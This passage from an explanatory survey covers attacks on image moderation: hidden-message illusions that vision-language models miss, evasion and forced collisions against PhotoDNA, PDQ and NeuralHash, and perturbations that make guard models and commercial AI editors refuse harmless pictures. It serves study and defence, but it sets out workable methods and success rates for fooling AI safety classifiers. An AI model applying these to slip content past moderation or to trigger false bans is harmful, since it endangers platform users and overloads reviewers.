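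Genuine HDR photos also differ from their ordinary versions, mainly in brightness. The check therefore removes broad differences in brightness first and then compares each small area. In simplified form, the disagreement is

1 − σ₁₂ / (σ₁σ₂).

Here σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two versions within the area, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The result is close to 0 if both versions have the same shapes in the same places. The check uses the largest disagreement anywhere in the picture because an average could hide a changed price or email address.

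The researchers chose the cut-off using 220 harmless HDR pictures and tested the check on 600 attack files. Some replaced the whole picture, while others changed only a detail. The check flagged all 600, but also one of 134 unaltered photos from eight phone models, a false-alarm rate of 0.75%. With so few photos, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Even so, a platform could respond to an alarm by discarding the gain map and keeping the post, so a wrongly flagged photo would lose only some brightness.

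Shen and colleagues also tested the check against an attacker who knew how it worked and wanted to keep different text in the two versions. Only one of 100 attempts evaded it. This is encouraging, but the evidence is narrow because the attempts changed only individual characters and the same team designed both the attack and the check.

### Messages that people can read and models can't

An attacker can also hide a message in a picture file that decodes the same way everywhere. AI image generators can arrange the trees and shadows of a landscape to form a word. Up close, people see a forest, but they can read the word from a distance or by squinting.

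In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this method to hide 62 slurs and hate symbols in 1,860 pictures. They cite an earlier report that people had already spread neo-Nazi symbols and slogans this way. Three members of the team looked at every picture, and at least two recognised the message in 1,571 of them. They recognised 1,031 at once and the other 540 only after blurring the picture or zooming out.

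The researchers then gave the 1,571 pictures to six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models. The best classifier, a public one called Q16, flagged 21% of the hidden slurs and 25% of the hidden symbols. Four commercial services from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft flagged 2% or less of either.

The illusion only partly explains why the commercial services did so badly. OpenAI's service, which has no hate category for pictures, flagged only 4% of the slurs and 3% of the symbols when they were shown openly. The vision-language models offer a fairer comparison. GPT-4o flagged every message shown openly but only about 3% of the illusions. Asking the models to look for hidden patterns made little difference, and they identified even simple hidden digits no more than 10% of the time.

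Qu and colleagues traced the failure to the models' encoders. They examined CLIP, which several of the public systems use, and found that it produced similar embeddings for two pictures of the same kind of scene, whatever word each contained. The captions CLIP learned from usually describe the obvious subject, so they would mention the forest but probably not a word formed by the trees.

In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models on CamHarmTI, a collection of over 4,500 posts. Each post contains a sentence with a missing word, which is hidden in the picture. Some words are made of objects, such as shells laid out as letters, and others are made of faint shading. In the hardest type, the people and things in a scene form the letters, as when a family on a beach spells out "die".

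Four people who knew that the pictures contained hidden words found 96–98% of them. Another 114 people, who didn't know about the hidden words, judged whether six posts were harmful. They were right in 64–89% of cases, depending on the type of disguise and whether they used a phone or a computer. However, all six posts were harmful, so someone who called every post harmful would have got a perfect score.

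The 12 models read between 29% and 91% of the words spelled out with objects but very few of the others. The paper's abstract says that ChatGPT-4o recognised 2.1% of the hidden words, but in the detailed results for the hardest type, LLaVA, a small public model, scored 2.1% and ChatGPT-4o scored only 0.3%. Larger versions of the same models did no better. This fits the explanation that the encoder causes the failures, because the larger versions have much bigger language models but similar encoders.

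The third study, *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses pictures closer to what people actually post. Its dataset, SmuggleBench, contains 1,700 pictures with disguised harmful text. The researchers found 1,100 of these online, in communities that try to evade moderation, and made the other 600. In 1,400 of the pictures, the text is hard for software to recognise because it is tiny, partly covered, handwritten, distorted, faint or hidden in scenery. In the other 300, software can recognise the text more easily but may miss its meaning, for example because it looks like part of a receipt or is buried in a page of other writing.

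The table compares how often people and models recognised the hidden words or symbols in the three collections.

| Collection and disguise | People | OpenAI's model | Google's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful illusions | 66% at once, the rest after blurring or zooming out | 6% (GPT-4o) | 3% (Gemini 2) |
| CamHarmTI, objects laid out as letters | 97% | 91% (GPT-4o) | 84% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| CamHarmTI, faint shading | 98% | 7% (GPT-4o) | 4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
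| CamHarmTI, letters formed by a scene | 96% | 0.3% (GPT-4o) | 0.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| SmuggleBench, all disguises | Legible to at least two of three people | 22% (GPT-5) | 37% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| SmuggleBench, text hidden in scenery | Legible to at least two of three people | 0.3% (GPT-5) | 2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The comparison favours people somewhat, because all three teams removed pictures that people couldn't read, and the people who checked the hateful illusions knew which messages to look for. An ordinary user scrolling past might miss many of them. But selection can't explain a gap between 96% and 0.3%. A bigger reason for caution is that none of the three studies tested the newer models that Shen and colleagues used, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so the gap may have narrowed.

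A model can read the harmful text in a picture and still call the picture safe. In the SmuggleBench pictures that mainly disguise the meaning, GPT-5 copied out the harmful text 45% of the time but called 99% of the pictures safe. Across the whole collection, it called 98.6% safe, compared with 84.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li, Ma and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the figures include pictures whose text the model might have accepted in plain type. GPT-5's figure may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to call things safe under the instructions it received.

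### Why a consistent decoder closes only one of these gaps

AlphaDog and DRJanus work only if the picture that a viewer's device produces from a file differs from the picture that the checking model receives. A platform can prevent this by decoding each upload once into an ordinary grid of pixels, deleting the alpha channel and gain map, then checking that picture and showing the same one to everyone. Whether the forbidden or the harmless version survives the conversion, the classifier and the viewers both receive it. Users lose transparent backgrounds and the extra brightness of HDR photos, unless the platform keeps those features and checks that the versions agree.

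Shrinking pictures for the model needs one more precaution, because viewers still get the larger version. If the platform shrinks each picture by averaging all its pixels, the small copy can't show a completely different scene.

None of this helps with words hidden in a landscape, because *V(F)* and *C(F)* are already the same. The model has all the pixels it needs but doesn't recognise the word. A platform therefore has to change the model or give it the picture in a form that makes the word easier to recognise.

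Blurring a picture and then increasing its contrast removes the fine detail of the scenery, much as looking from a distance does. Qu and colleagues found that this raised the share of hateful illusions flagged by GPT-4o from 3% to 70%, and by Q16 from 21% to 82%. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that shrinking the picture also helped models read hidden words. A platform could therefore check a blurred or shrunken copy as well as the original, though it would have to run the model more than once. These figures count only the hidden messages that the models caught, so they don't measure how many harmless pictures the extra check would wrongly flag.

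Training helps too, but it's unclear what the models learn from it. In the CamHarmTI study, Li, Zhou and colleagues retrained only the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small public model, on 500 examples of each disguise. The share of words the model could read in the hardest disguise rose from 0.5% to 89%. But the test pictures came from the same process as the training pictures, so a new kind of disguise might still fool the model.

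Li, Ma and colleagues retrained the whole of the same model on half of SmuggleBench and an equal number of harmless pictures. On the other half of SmuggleBench, the retrained model called 13.5% of the harmful pictures safe, down from 95%, but it could read only 35% of the texts, up from 25%. They suspect it mostly learned what disguised pictures look like. It flagged about 85% of the pictures with text hidden in scenery but could read the text in only 9% of them.

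A model that relies on appearance may also flag innocent pictures that look similar. After the training, the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly flagged rose from 1.6% to 8.2%, or from about 16,000 to 82,000 per million. The researchers also tried step-by-step instructions on a much larger model. These raised false alarms less, from 1.5% to 4.2%, but the share of harmful pictures that the model classified as safe fell only from 90% to 83%, and its failure rate on text hidden in scenery was still 99%.

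## Can matching against known images be fooled?

Matching software only has to recognise copies of pictures that reviewers have already banned, whereas a classifier has to work out what a picture shows. An attacker can fool the matching in two ways. Evasion means altering a banned picture until it no longer matches, and a forced collision means altering a harmless picture until it matches a banned one. Researchers have achieved both with the three best-known matching functions, although some of the forced collisions count only under a very loose definition of a match.

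### Why companies share fingerprints

Comparing an upload with a list of known pictures is fast, and a match means somebody has already judged the picture. Platforms use such lists to find child sexual abuse material, terrorist recruitment videos and intimate pictures posted without consent. The lists are more useful if companies share them, but a company can't send its competitors child abuse pictures. Companies therefore exchange digital fingerprints called perceptual hashes. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that these can show that two files are the same or similar even without the original picture.

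In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) provides fingerprints of known abuse material and collects reports from companies that find it. It received over 21 million reports in 2020, according to *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021). *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) cites a figure of 47.2 million entries for NCMEC's database.

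Most research concerns three functions:

| | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Microsoft and Hany Farid, 2009 | Facebook (now Meta), 2019 | Apple, 2021 |
| Fingerprint | 1,152 bits | 256 bits | 96 bits |
| Method | Conventional image processing | Conventional image processing | Neural network |
| Design | Confidential | Public | Extracted from Apple devices by researchers |
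| Use | More than 150 organisations | Meta and others | Present on Apple devices, purpose undisclosed |

### How a picture becomes 256 bits

*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) explains that a cryptographic hash, the kind software uses to check that a download is intact, changes completely if a single pixel changes, whereas a perceptual hash is meant to tolerate minor edits.

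PDQ is the easiest of the three to follow because its design is public. It turns a photo into a fingerprint of 256 bits, according to Meta, in these steps:

1. The software converts the picture to grey, smooths it and shrinks it to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes colour and fine detail.
2. A discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, describes the small picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. PDQ keeps the strengths of 256 broad patterns, which capture the coarse layout of light and dark.
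3. Each strength above the median becomes a 1 and each of the others a 0.
4. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their fingerprints differ. This count is the Hamming distance.
5. If the distance is no larger than a threshold *T*, the pictures match. PDQ's documentation suggests a threshold of 31.

If a website's compression changes 9 of the 256 bits in a listed picture's fingerprint, the copy still matches. It would stop matching if 32 bits changed.

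A simple calculation makes accidental matches look impossible. If fingerprints were random, each bit of one would differ from the same bit of the other with probability ½. Two fingerprints would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of

√(256 × ½ × ½) = 8.

An accidental match at 31 bits would be (128 − 31) / 8 ≈ 12 standard deviations below the average. Its probability is about 1 in 10³⁷, so a platform could compare a billion uploads a day with a million listed pictures and never expect to see one.

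But fingerprints of real pictures aren't random, because two photographs with, for example, a bright sky above dark ground share some of their coarse structure and therefore some of their bits. Jain and colleagues compared 500,000 pictures with a list of 100,000 unrelated ones. With a PDQ threshold of 70, about 0.02% matched something on the list. Random fingerprints would have produced a match for about one picture in 80 million, so real pictures matched more than 10,000 times as often. The calculation for random fingerprints also doesn't account for attackers, who search for a picture with the fingerprint they need.

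### Accidental matches between faces

Two different pictures of similar subjects can have matching hashes even if nobody has altered them. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for such pairs in collections of ordinary photographs, including about 200,000 celebrity portraits.

NeuralHash's fingerprints have 96 bits, so two random ones would be identical with probability 1/2⁹⁶. Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of fingerprints, somebody looking for any identical pair would need about 2⁴⁸ random fingerprints, or 280 trillion. The researchers found several pairs of portraits with identical fingerprints after computing only about 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The portraits in each pair looked different to people.

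Those 65,536 portraits form about 2.1 billion pairs. If only one of those pairs collides, then at that rate a new portrait has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching something on a list of a million portraits. This is only an illustration, because lists of banned material don't consist of celebrity portraits. But it shows why an error rate measured on landscapes and household objects may greatly understate the error rate for pictures of people.

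PhotoDNA had a similar weakness. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found pairs of different pictures with very similar fingerprints after about 25,000 to 131,000 computations, depending on the threshold. A European Commission report in 2023 put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. The researchers traced that estimate to a 2019 report by Farid, who co-developed PhotoDNA, but the report didn't explain how he arrived at it. They told both companies about their results before publication. Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results, and the PhotoDNA results apply to the version now in use.

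### Altering a listed picture so that it no longer matches

To avoid a match, an attacker has to alter a picture on the list enough to move its fingerprint beyond the threshold without ruining the picture. The fingerprint is a perceptual hash, which changes gradually as the picture changes, so an attacker who can compute it can see whether each alteration helps. This is much better feedback than a social network's decision to keep or remove a post.

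Jain and colleagues tested PDQ and four simpler functions against an attacker who could compute the fingerprint of any picture but didn't know how the function worked. They attacked 1,000 listed pictures in each of ten runs, and only one picture, with one of the simpler functions, failed to evade the match. For PDQ, they used thresholds of 70 to 90 bits, and a picture that differs from the original by more than 70 bits also evades the suggested limit of 31.

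The researchers describe most of the alterations as imperceptible. At the highest PDQ threshold, 73% of the pictures needed a typical change per pixel of no more than a tenth of the full range, or about 25/255. That is about three times 8/255, a common limit on the maximum change to any pixel. The attack worked on small grey versions of the pictures, so its changes may look more like uneven lighting than grain, but "imperceptible" still seems generous. PDQ required more visible changes than the other functions.

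A platform could respond by adding the altered picture's fingerprint to its list. To test this, the researchers made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures. The versions' fingerprints differed from one another by roughly the threshold for a match, so listing one would often fail to catch the next. The pornographic advertisers on Tieba also relied on posting many versions of the same picture, although they altered theirs by hand.

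NeuralHash was easier to evade because it is a neural network, so an attacker with a copy can compute its gradients. It converts a picture into a list of 128 numbers, similar to the embeddings described earlier, and derives a 96-bit fingerprint from them. Struppek and colleagues changed the fingerprints of all 10,000 pictures they tried. In their first test, one changed bit counted as success, but a system that tolerates small differences could still match such a picture. They therefore repeated the test with stricter requirements, up to changing more than half the bits, and still succeeded every time. Even at the strictest setting, the pictures stayed close to the originals, with an average structural similarity of 0.96.

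The team also applied ordinary edits to 1.28 million photographs. Moderate JPEG compression changed only about 2% of the bits, but some edits available in any image editor changed more than a quarter. Someone trying to evade detection might therefore need no technical knowledge.

PhotoDNA was harder for outsiders to study because organisations that use it have to sign confidentiality agreements. In 2021, somebody leaked what appeared to be a working copy. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023), in *Squint Hard Enough*, used that copy to test an attacker who learns only whether two pictures match. In under an hour, they altered a picture of a boat so that its fingerprint was more than twice as far from the original's as their threshold allowed. The altered picture still clearly showed the boat. This shows that evasion is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

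Some researchers dispute that these functions are weak. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, found that PhotoDNA withstands common processing such as lossy compression, but not every ordinary edit. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) went further, concluding that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are all notably robust when the attacker can't see how they work.

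That conclusion conflicts with Jain's results for PDQ, but the disagreement matters less now that researchers know how all three functions work. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function that produced the same fingerprints as PhotoDNA for a large set of test pictures. With this description, the researchers could easily produce high-quality altered pictures that evaded the match. The paper is a preprint, but the news site CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks affect the deployed version.

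Some researchers have tried to strengthen existing functions without replacing them. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes DualShield, which includes a step that slightly alters a picture before publication so that its fingerprint is harder to change later. For most functions tested, this step left the rate of matches between unrelated pictures unchanged or near zero, but with two of them it visibly altered the picture's texture. The step could suit a photographer or a news agency, but it can't help with abuse material, because the people who first circulate it won't protect its fingerprint.

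### Altering a harmless picture so that it matches

Forcing a collision is usually harder than evading a match, because an evader can move the fingerprint in any direction, while a forger has to match a particular fingerprint. The forger also needs to know a fingerprint on the list or have a picture that is probably on it.

Struppek and colleagues used 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for a list of banned pictures. For each of 10,000 other pictures, they found the closest fingerprint on the list and tried to alter the picture so that its own fingerprint matched exactly. This worked for 91%. Matching one particular fingerprint would be harder than matching the closest of 20,580.

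Many of the forged pictures had patches of odd colour. The largest change to any pixel value averaged at least 40/255, although the researchers considered the changes barely noticeable in most pictures. Someone who received such a picture might notice a slight stain without suspecting anything.

Prokos and colleagues tried the same thing against PhotoDNA and PDQ, using 30 randomly chosen pairs of pictures. Each pair had a starting picture, such as one of a kayak, and an unrelated target. With PDQ, all 30 attacks succeeded within about three hours. With PhotoDNA, the paper's main account reports that 17 of the 30 succeeded in about four hours, but its comparison of several versions of the attack gives success rates of 83% to 90%.

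The PDQ result depends on what counts as a match. The researchers set their threshold at 90 bits because the closest two of 157 unrelated pictures differed in 92. A forged picture only had to get slightly closer than that to succeed, and almost none of the matches just under 90 would count at PDQ's suggested threshold of 31. With enough time, the attack produced identical fingerprints for every picture, but the forged pictures had significant visible noise. The test therefore shows that PDQ collisions are possible, but not that an attacker can make one at the suggested threshold that a victim would happily save or share.

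In 2026, Deryck and colleagues reported that they could make images that still look good but have exactly the same PhotoDNA fingerprint as a different image. This took seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or close to 100%. Earlier attacks took hours and achieved only approximate matches. The researchers' mathematical description of PhotoDNA also let them recover the rough shapes in a picture from its fingerprint, which contradicts the designer's claim that PhotoDNA is irreversible. A leaked list of fingerprints would therefore give forgers targets to match and could reveal rough shapes from the victims' pictures.

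### Moving the threshold

A platform can make evasion harder by raising the matching threshold, *T*, but this makes forging a match easier. With PDQ, an evader has to change at least *T* + 1 bits of the picture's hash. An unrelated picture's hash typically starts about 128 bits away from its target, so a forger has to correct about 128 − *T* bits.

| PDQ threshold | Bits an evader must change | Bits a forger must typically correct |
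|---|---|---|
| 31 | 32 | 97 |
| 70 | 71 | 58 |
| 90 | 91 | 38 |

The number of bits measures the effort only roughly, since some bits are easier to change than others. But the table shows why the forgeries at a threshold of 90 looked much better than those that matched closely.

Raising the threshold also produces more false alarms, even when nobody is attacking the system. Jain and colleagues estimated how many pictures PDQ would wrongly flag if WhatsApp compared 4.5 billion a day, its volume in 2017, with a list of 100,000. They estimated about 1 million a day at a threshold of 70, 130 million at 85 and 1.6 billion at 90. NCMEC's list is far longer, so it would produce more false alarms.

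Those figures don't apply to a system with a threshold of 31. The researchers originally tested lower thresholds too, but the false alarm rate at the lowest ones fell to about zero after they removed duplicate pictures from their collection. They considered such thresholds unrealistic for detecting illegal content, though a company that reports users to the authorities might well choose one and accept missing more altered copies. Their study supports the claim that raising the threshold can't stop evasion without causing an unacceptable number of false alarms, but not that hash matching in general would flag a billion innocent pictures a day.

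### Apple's plan to check pictures on the phone

A server can compare pictures only if it can read them. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read them, so governments and companies became interested in client-side scanning, in which the user's own device checks a picture before encrypting it. In 2019, senior law enforcement officials from the US, the UK and Australia asked Facebook to delay its plans for more encryption until someone had found a way to check encrypted pictures.

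In August 2021, Apple announced such a system for pictures uploaded to iCloud. The user's device would compute each picture's NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list of hashes of known child abuse material. If an account collected enough matches, Apple could decrypt the matching pictures, review them and report the user. Apple put the chance of incorrectly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

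Researchers soon extracted NeuralHash from Apple's devices and forged collisions. Jain and colleagues report that Apple responded by calling access to the model "expected behavior". Such access is hard to avoid if phones do the checking, because each phone needs a copy of the function. An attacker can then test as many alterations as they like without uploading anything, so they avoid the risk of flagged queries, which makes a hidden classifier harder to attack.

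*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper by security experts, argues that an alteration that confuses one perceptual hash is likely to confuse many others, and that attackers could also tamper with the list of known images. Struppek and colleagues warn that a government could add political pictures to the list, or spread altered protest photos that match entries already on it, and so identify the people who saved them. Users couldn't check what is on the list because it is secret.

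After strong criticism over privacy and security, Apple withdrew the plan, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. NeuralHash itself stayed on Apple's devices.

Legislators continued to pursue the idea. An EU regulation of 2021 temporarily allowed service providers to process personal data to detect and report child abuse material, without prescribing a technology. The European Commission later proposed requiring messaging services to detect such material. Britain's Online Safety Bill, which became law in 2023, created new ways to regulate harmful content, and Struppek reads it as pointing towards scanning as well. American companies that find child abuse material must report it to NCMEC, as Prokos and colleagues note. Laws that permit scanning, require scanning or require reporting place different demands on a matching function. A forged match can do more harm when a law relies more heavily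 on automatic matches in private messages.

### Can further checks make up for a weak fingerprint?

Apple's plan didn't rely on a single match. Requiring several matches greatly reduces accidental accusations, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each harmless picture has a one in a million chance of matching and that a user uploads 10,000. The expected number of matches is λ = 0.01, and the chance of at least *k* matches is roughly

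λᵏ / k!

For one match, this is 1%. For five, it is about one in 1.2 trillion.

The formula assumes that the matches are independent. A parent with hundreds of similar portraits of one child might get several false matches for the same reason. An attacker can also defeat the safeguard by sending someone five forged pictures instead of one. The safeguard doesn't help against evasion and may make it easier, because an offender who evades most matches can stay below the limit. Jain and colleagues modelled users who each sent 1,000 pictures. Users with 100 altered illegal pictures were about as likely to reach the limit as users with none, though this result also depends on the study's loose thresholds.

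A second hash that runs only on the company's server is a better defence against forgeries, because a forger would have to match both functions without being able to run the second one themselves. PhotoDNA's history suggests that secrets shared with many organisations eventually leak, but a function kept on one company's servers is easier to protect. However, if the server runs the second hash only on pictures that the first has flagged, it never checks a picture that evaded the first. Running both on every picture could catch more evasions, but it would also produce more false alarms and require more computing.

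Forged matches are less likely to get past human reviewers, who can see that a supposed abuse picture shows a kayak. Prokos and colleagues consider this the main reason why collisions have done limited harm in systems that check pictures on a server. The provider can already see those pictures, so a review reveals nothing new to it. In an encrypted service, however, the false match itself gives the provider access to a private picture before a reviewer can reject the match. Attackers could also spread enough forged pictures to overload the reviewers. Even if the police later dismiss a report, the person reported can lose their account, since providers often ban people they report, whatever the outcome.

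## Can harmless pictures be made to look forbidden?

An attacker can alter a harmless picture so that a model classes it as forbidden, without having to make it match any listed picture. Researchers have fooled guard models, which screen requests before an AI assistant acts on them, and the filters of commercial image editors in this way. They haven't shown that such a picture would get anybody banned from a social network.

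Induced false alarms are a separate threat from evasion because they harm different people. An evader posts the altered picture and risks their own account, while someone who wants a false alarm can leave an altered picture on a photo-sharing site and wait for other people to use it. Those people may then lose a post or an account. If enough people post such pictures, the platform's reviewers have to check many harmless pictures, which delays their review of real violations.

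### Resembling many unsafe pictures at once

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, imagine a company that wants to disrupt a rival's image-editing service. The company spreads altered photos of landscapes and pets. When the rival's customers download these photos and ask for an edit, the rival's guard model blocks the request. This attack is difficult because a guard model checks the picture and the request together, and the attacker doesn't know what the customers will ask for.

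An older method, from *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024), made assistants refuse harmless questions by tuning the perturbation on sample requests. Shi and colleagues tried it on Llama Guard 3 Vision, a public guard model from Meta. In one test, it caused a false alarm in 96.5% of cases with the sample requests but 68.7% with requests not used in tuning.

Their own method changes what the picture appears to show, so that the request matters less. Like the transfer attacks described earlier, it moves the picture's embedding towards a target, but the target is a whole collection of unsafe pictures. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that increases

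log[(1/N) × the sum over j of exp(sim(E(x + δ), zⱼ) / τ)].

Here E is the guard model's encoder, z₁ to z_N are the embeddings of the unsafe pictures, and τ controls how strongly the nearest ones dominate. If τ is 0.1 and the altered picture has a similarity of 0.5 to one unsafe picture and 0.3 to another, the first gets about 88% of the weight in the next step and the second about 12%. The method also rewards perturbations that make the guard model output "unsafe" for a sample request.

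Shi and colleagues argue that an attack with a single target needlessly copies that picture's colours and textures, which have little to do with why it is unsafe, while using many targets pushes the perturbation towards what unsafe pictures have in common. Many targets may also help simply because a large collection is more likely to contain something close to the harmless picture, and the formula favours close targets. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

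The attack succeeded in 38% of cases with one unsafe picture, 82% with 50, and 85% with 100. With only one, it did worse than the older method, which uses none.

The researchers tested four public guard models on everyday photographs. They sampled 100 from each of two research collections and dropped any that Llama Guard flagged before alteration. To simulate users, they had a language model write ten requests for each picture, such as questions about it or instructions to edit it. They replaced any request that caused an alarm when paired with the unaltered picture, so ordinary mistakes have almost no effect on the results.

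The paper reports an overall success rate of 78–84%. Its detailed results for these simulated requests range from 75.6% to 85.9% with a budget of 16/255, and from 70.4% to 80.6% with 8/255. On Llama Guard, the attack also worked in 75% to 78% of cases without any text, a setup closer to how an upload filter operates.

An attacker can also choose which violation the system detects. When the researchers used only violent pictures as targets, Llama Guard assigned the violent crime category in 80.6% of cases. When the targets came from its category for sex-related crimes, it assigned that category in 79.8% of cases. The category matters because a platform may delete a post for one kind of violation and close the account for another.

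Shi and colleagues call the altered pictures visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they report no test with viewers. They rely on examples and on LPIPS, a computed measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical pictures. The altered pictures scored 0.21 at the smaller budget and 0.31 at the larger, so some people might well notice the larger change.

The biggest limitation is that the attacker had full access to the guard model. Pictures made for one of the four models fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The researchers present this as convenient for the attacker, whose own service would keep working, but it also means the attack would nearly always fail against a platform's hidden classifier.

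Simple processing protected the guard model only modestly. At the smaller budget, JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate against Llama Guard from 78.4% to 71.2%, and the most effective kind of smoothing cut it to 61.4%. In the 2024 study, training a model on altered pictures reduced refusals to around 60% but also made the model significantly less accurate.

Shi and colleagues call the threat unexplored, which is true only of guard models that check pictures. Besides the 2024 work on assistants, *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already used false alarms in text safeguards to block legitimate requests.

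### Tests on closed systems

The best evidence that false alarms are possible without access to the model comes from *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which sought to protect photos by altering them so that commercial AI editors would refuse to manipulate them. *MIRAGE* tested OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on 100 pictures from an editing benchmark and 48 photos of people, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each service refused more than 88% of the edits. The services accepted most pictures altered by older protective methods, so they weren't refusing everything.

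These perturbations probably transferred so much better because Nasery and colleagues prepared them on a varied set of public encoders and moderation models, whereas Shi and colleagues used one guard model at a time. Nasery and colleagues also randomly cropped, blurred and compressed the picture during preparation. Blur, JPEG compression and halving the picture's size made almost no difference in tests on the photos of people. A crop like those in social media previews, with added contrast and sharpening, lowered GPT-Image's refusal rate to about 72%.

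Refusing an edit is much milder than closing an account. Nasery and colleagues point out that a provider loses little by refusing a harmless request and a great deal by producing a harmful picture, so its filter tends to refuse. A social network has more reason to be careful about banning a paying advertiser or a popular user. The study didn't measure blocked uploads or bans, and its results may not last, since Grok's refusal rate changed significantly between early and mid-June 2026.

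The researchers also tried to undo the alteration. Using public encoders to push the picture away from the unsafe targets reduced refusals to 12.5% on Gemini and Grok. A platform couldn't safely do this to every upload, because it might also make forbidden pictures look harmless. Cleaning the picture with an AI image editor was less effective, and GPT-Image still refused about 56% of the time.

There is no comparable figure for the moderation services that websites rent. Alecci and colleagues counted only pictures that went from flagged to passed, so their audit can't show how easily a picture can go from passed to flagged.

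### A billion uploads a day

Even without an attacker, most alarms on a large platform can be false. Suppose that people upload 1 billion pictures a day and that 1 in 10,000 breaks the rules. A classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If *v* is the share of violations, *r* the share of them that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless pictures that it flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

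v × r / [v × r + (1 − v) × f].

The classifier correctly flags 95,000 of the 100,000 forbidden pictures. It also flags about 1 million of the 999.9 million harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of the pictures it flags are forbidden. The table shows what happens if an attacker gets another 100,000 harmless pictures flagged, both with this classifier and with one that makes a tenth as many false alarms.

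| Invented example | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of harmless pictures flagged | 95,000 | 999,900 | 8.7% |
| The same, with the attack | 95,000 | 1,099,900 | 8.0% |
| 0.01% of harmless pictures flagged | 95,000 | 99,990 | 48.7% |
| The same, with the attack | 95,000 | 199,990 | 32.2% |

The attack increases the first classifier's false alarms by only 10% but doubles the second's. An attack therefore increases the platform's workload by a larger proportion when the classifier is more accurate, although the total workload is still far smaller.

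If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per picture, 100,000 extra alarms take about 830 hours, or the daily work of just over 100 people. The first platform would already need more than 1,100 people to check every alarm, so the extra alarms would add less than 10% to its workload. But an attacker who can choose the category could send all 100,000 to a small team of specialists. If that team normally handles 1,000 alarms a day, it would need more than three months to clear the extra ones at its usual pace.

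Getting 100,000 pictures flagged is the hard part. People would have to upload 125,000 altered pictures at a success rate of 80%, or 2.7 million at 3.7%, the best rate between Shi's guard models. A popular meme could spread that widely by itself, but once a reviewer had cleared it, the platform could apply the decision to every matching copy.

### What a false flag costs a person

However rare mistaken flags are, they do the same harm to the person flagged. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes a young woman in Baltimore County who used Instagram to show pictures of her dogs. Meta disabled her account for child sexual exploitation, without warning according to her mother. Meta restored the account and told the family "We got this wrong" only after a local television station got involved.

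This error was accidental. Nothing in the report suggests that anybody had tampered with a picture, and it isn't clear that a picture caused the error. But a false alarm that someone caused deliberately could have the same consequences, and the victim would have as little idea why it happened.

Many others say the same thing happened to them. According to CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*, nearly 60,000 people have signed a petition about wrongly disabled accounts. A signature doesn't prove that a ban was wrong, but the individual stories show how a ban can affect people. A gym owner lost her business's pages, a grandfather worried the police would come to his door, and a teacher said Meta rejected his appeal within minutes. In Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’*, a great-grandmother suspects a family photo led to her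 ban, but Meta never told her what triggered it.

An arrest is much less likely than a lost account. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, consider an attacker who sends somebody harmless pictures that register as abuse material, so that the authorities investigate the recipient. Levy was a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson at GCHQ, an intelligence agency, but they say their paper isn't intended to represent government policy. They argue that several independent checks take place before a case reaches the police. In 2021, Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC, and 20,038 of them went to local police forces.

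But those checks take up investigators' time. According to press accounts cited by CBS News, an abuse investigator testified in a trial against Meta in New Mexico that the company's AI was inundating investigators with false reports. Those reports seem to be accidental too, but they show that false alarms are a realistic danger to investigators' ability to keep up.

### Appeal rights in the European Union

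The EU's Digital Services Act gives a wrongly flagged user several rights. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules must explain why, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not let software alone decide the complaint. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. The user can still go to court. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

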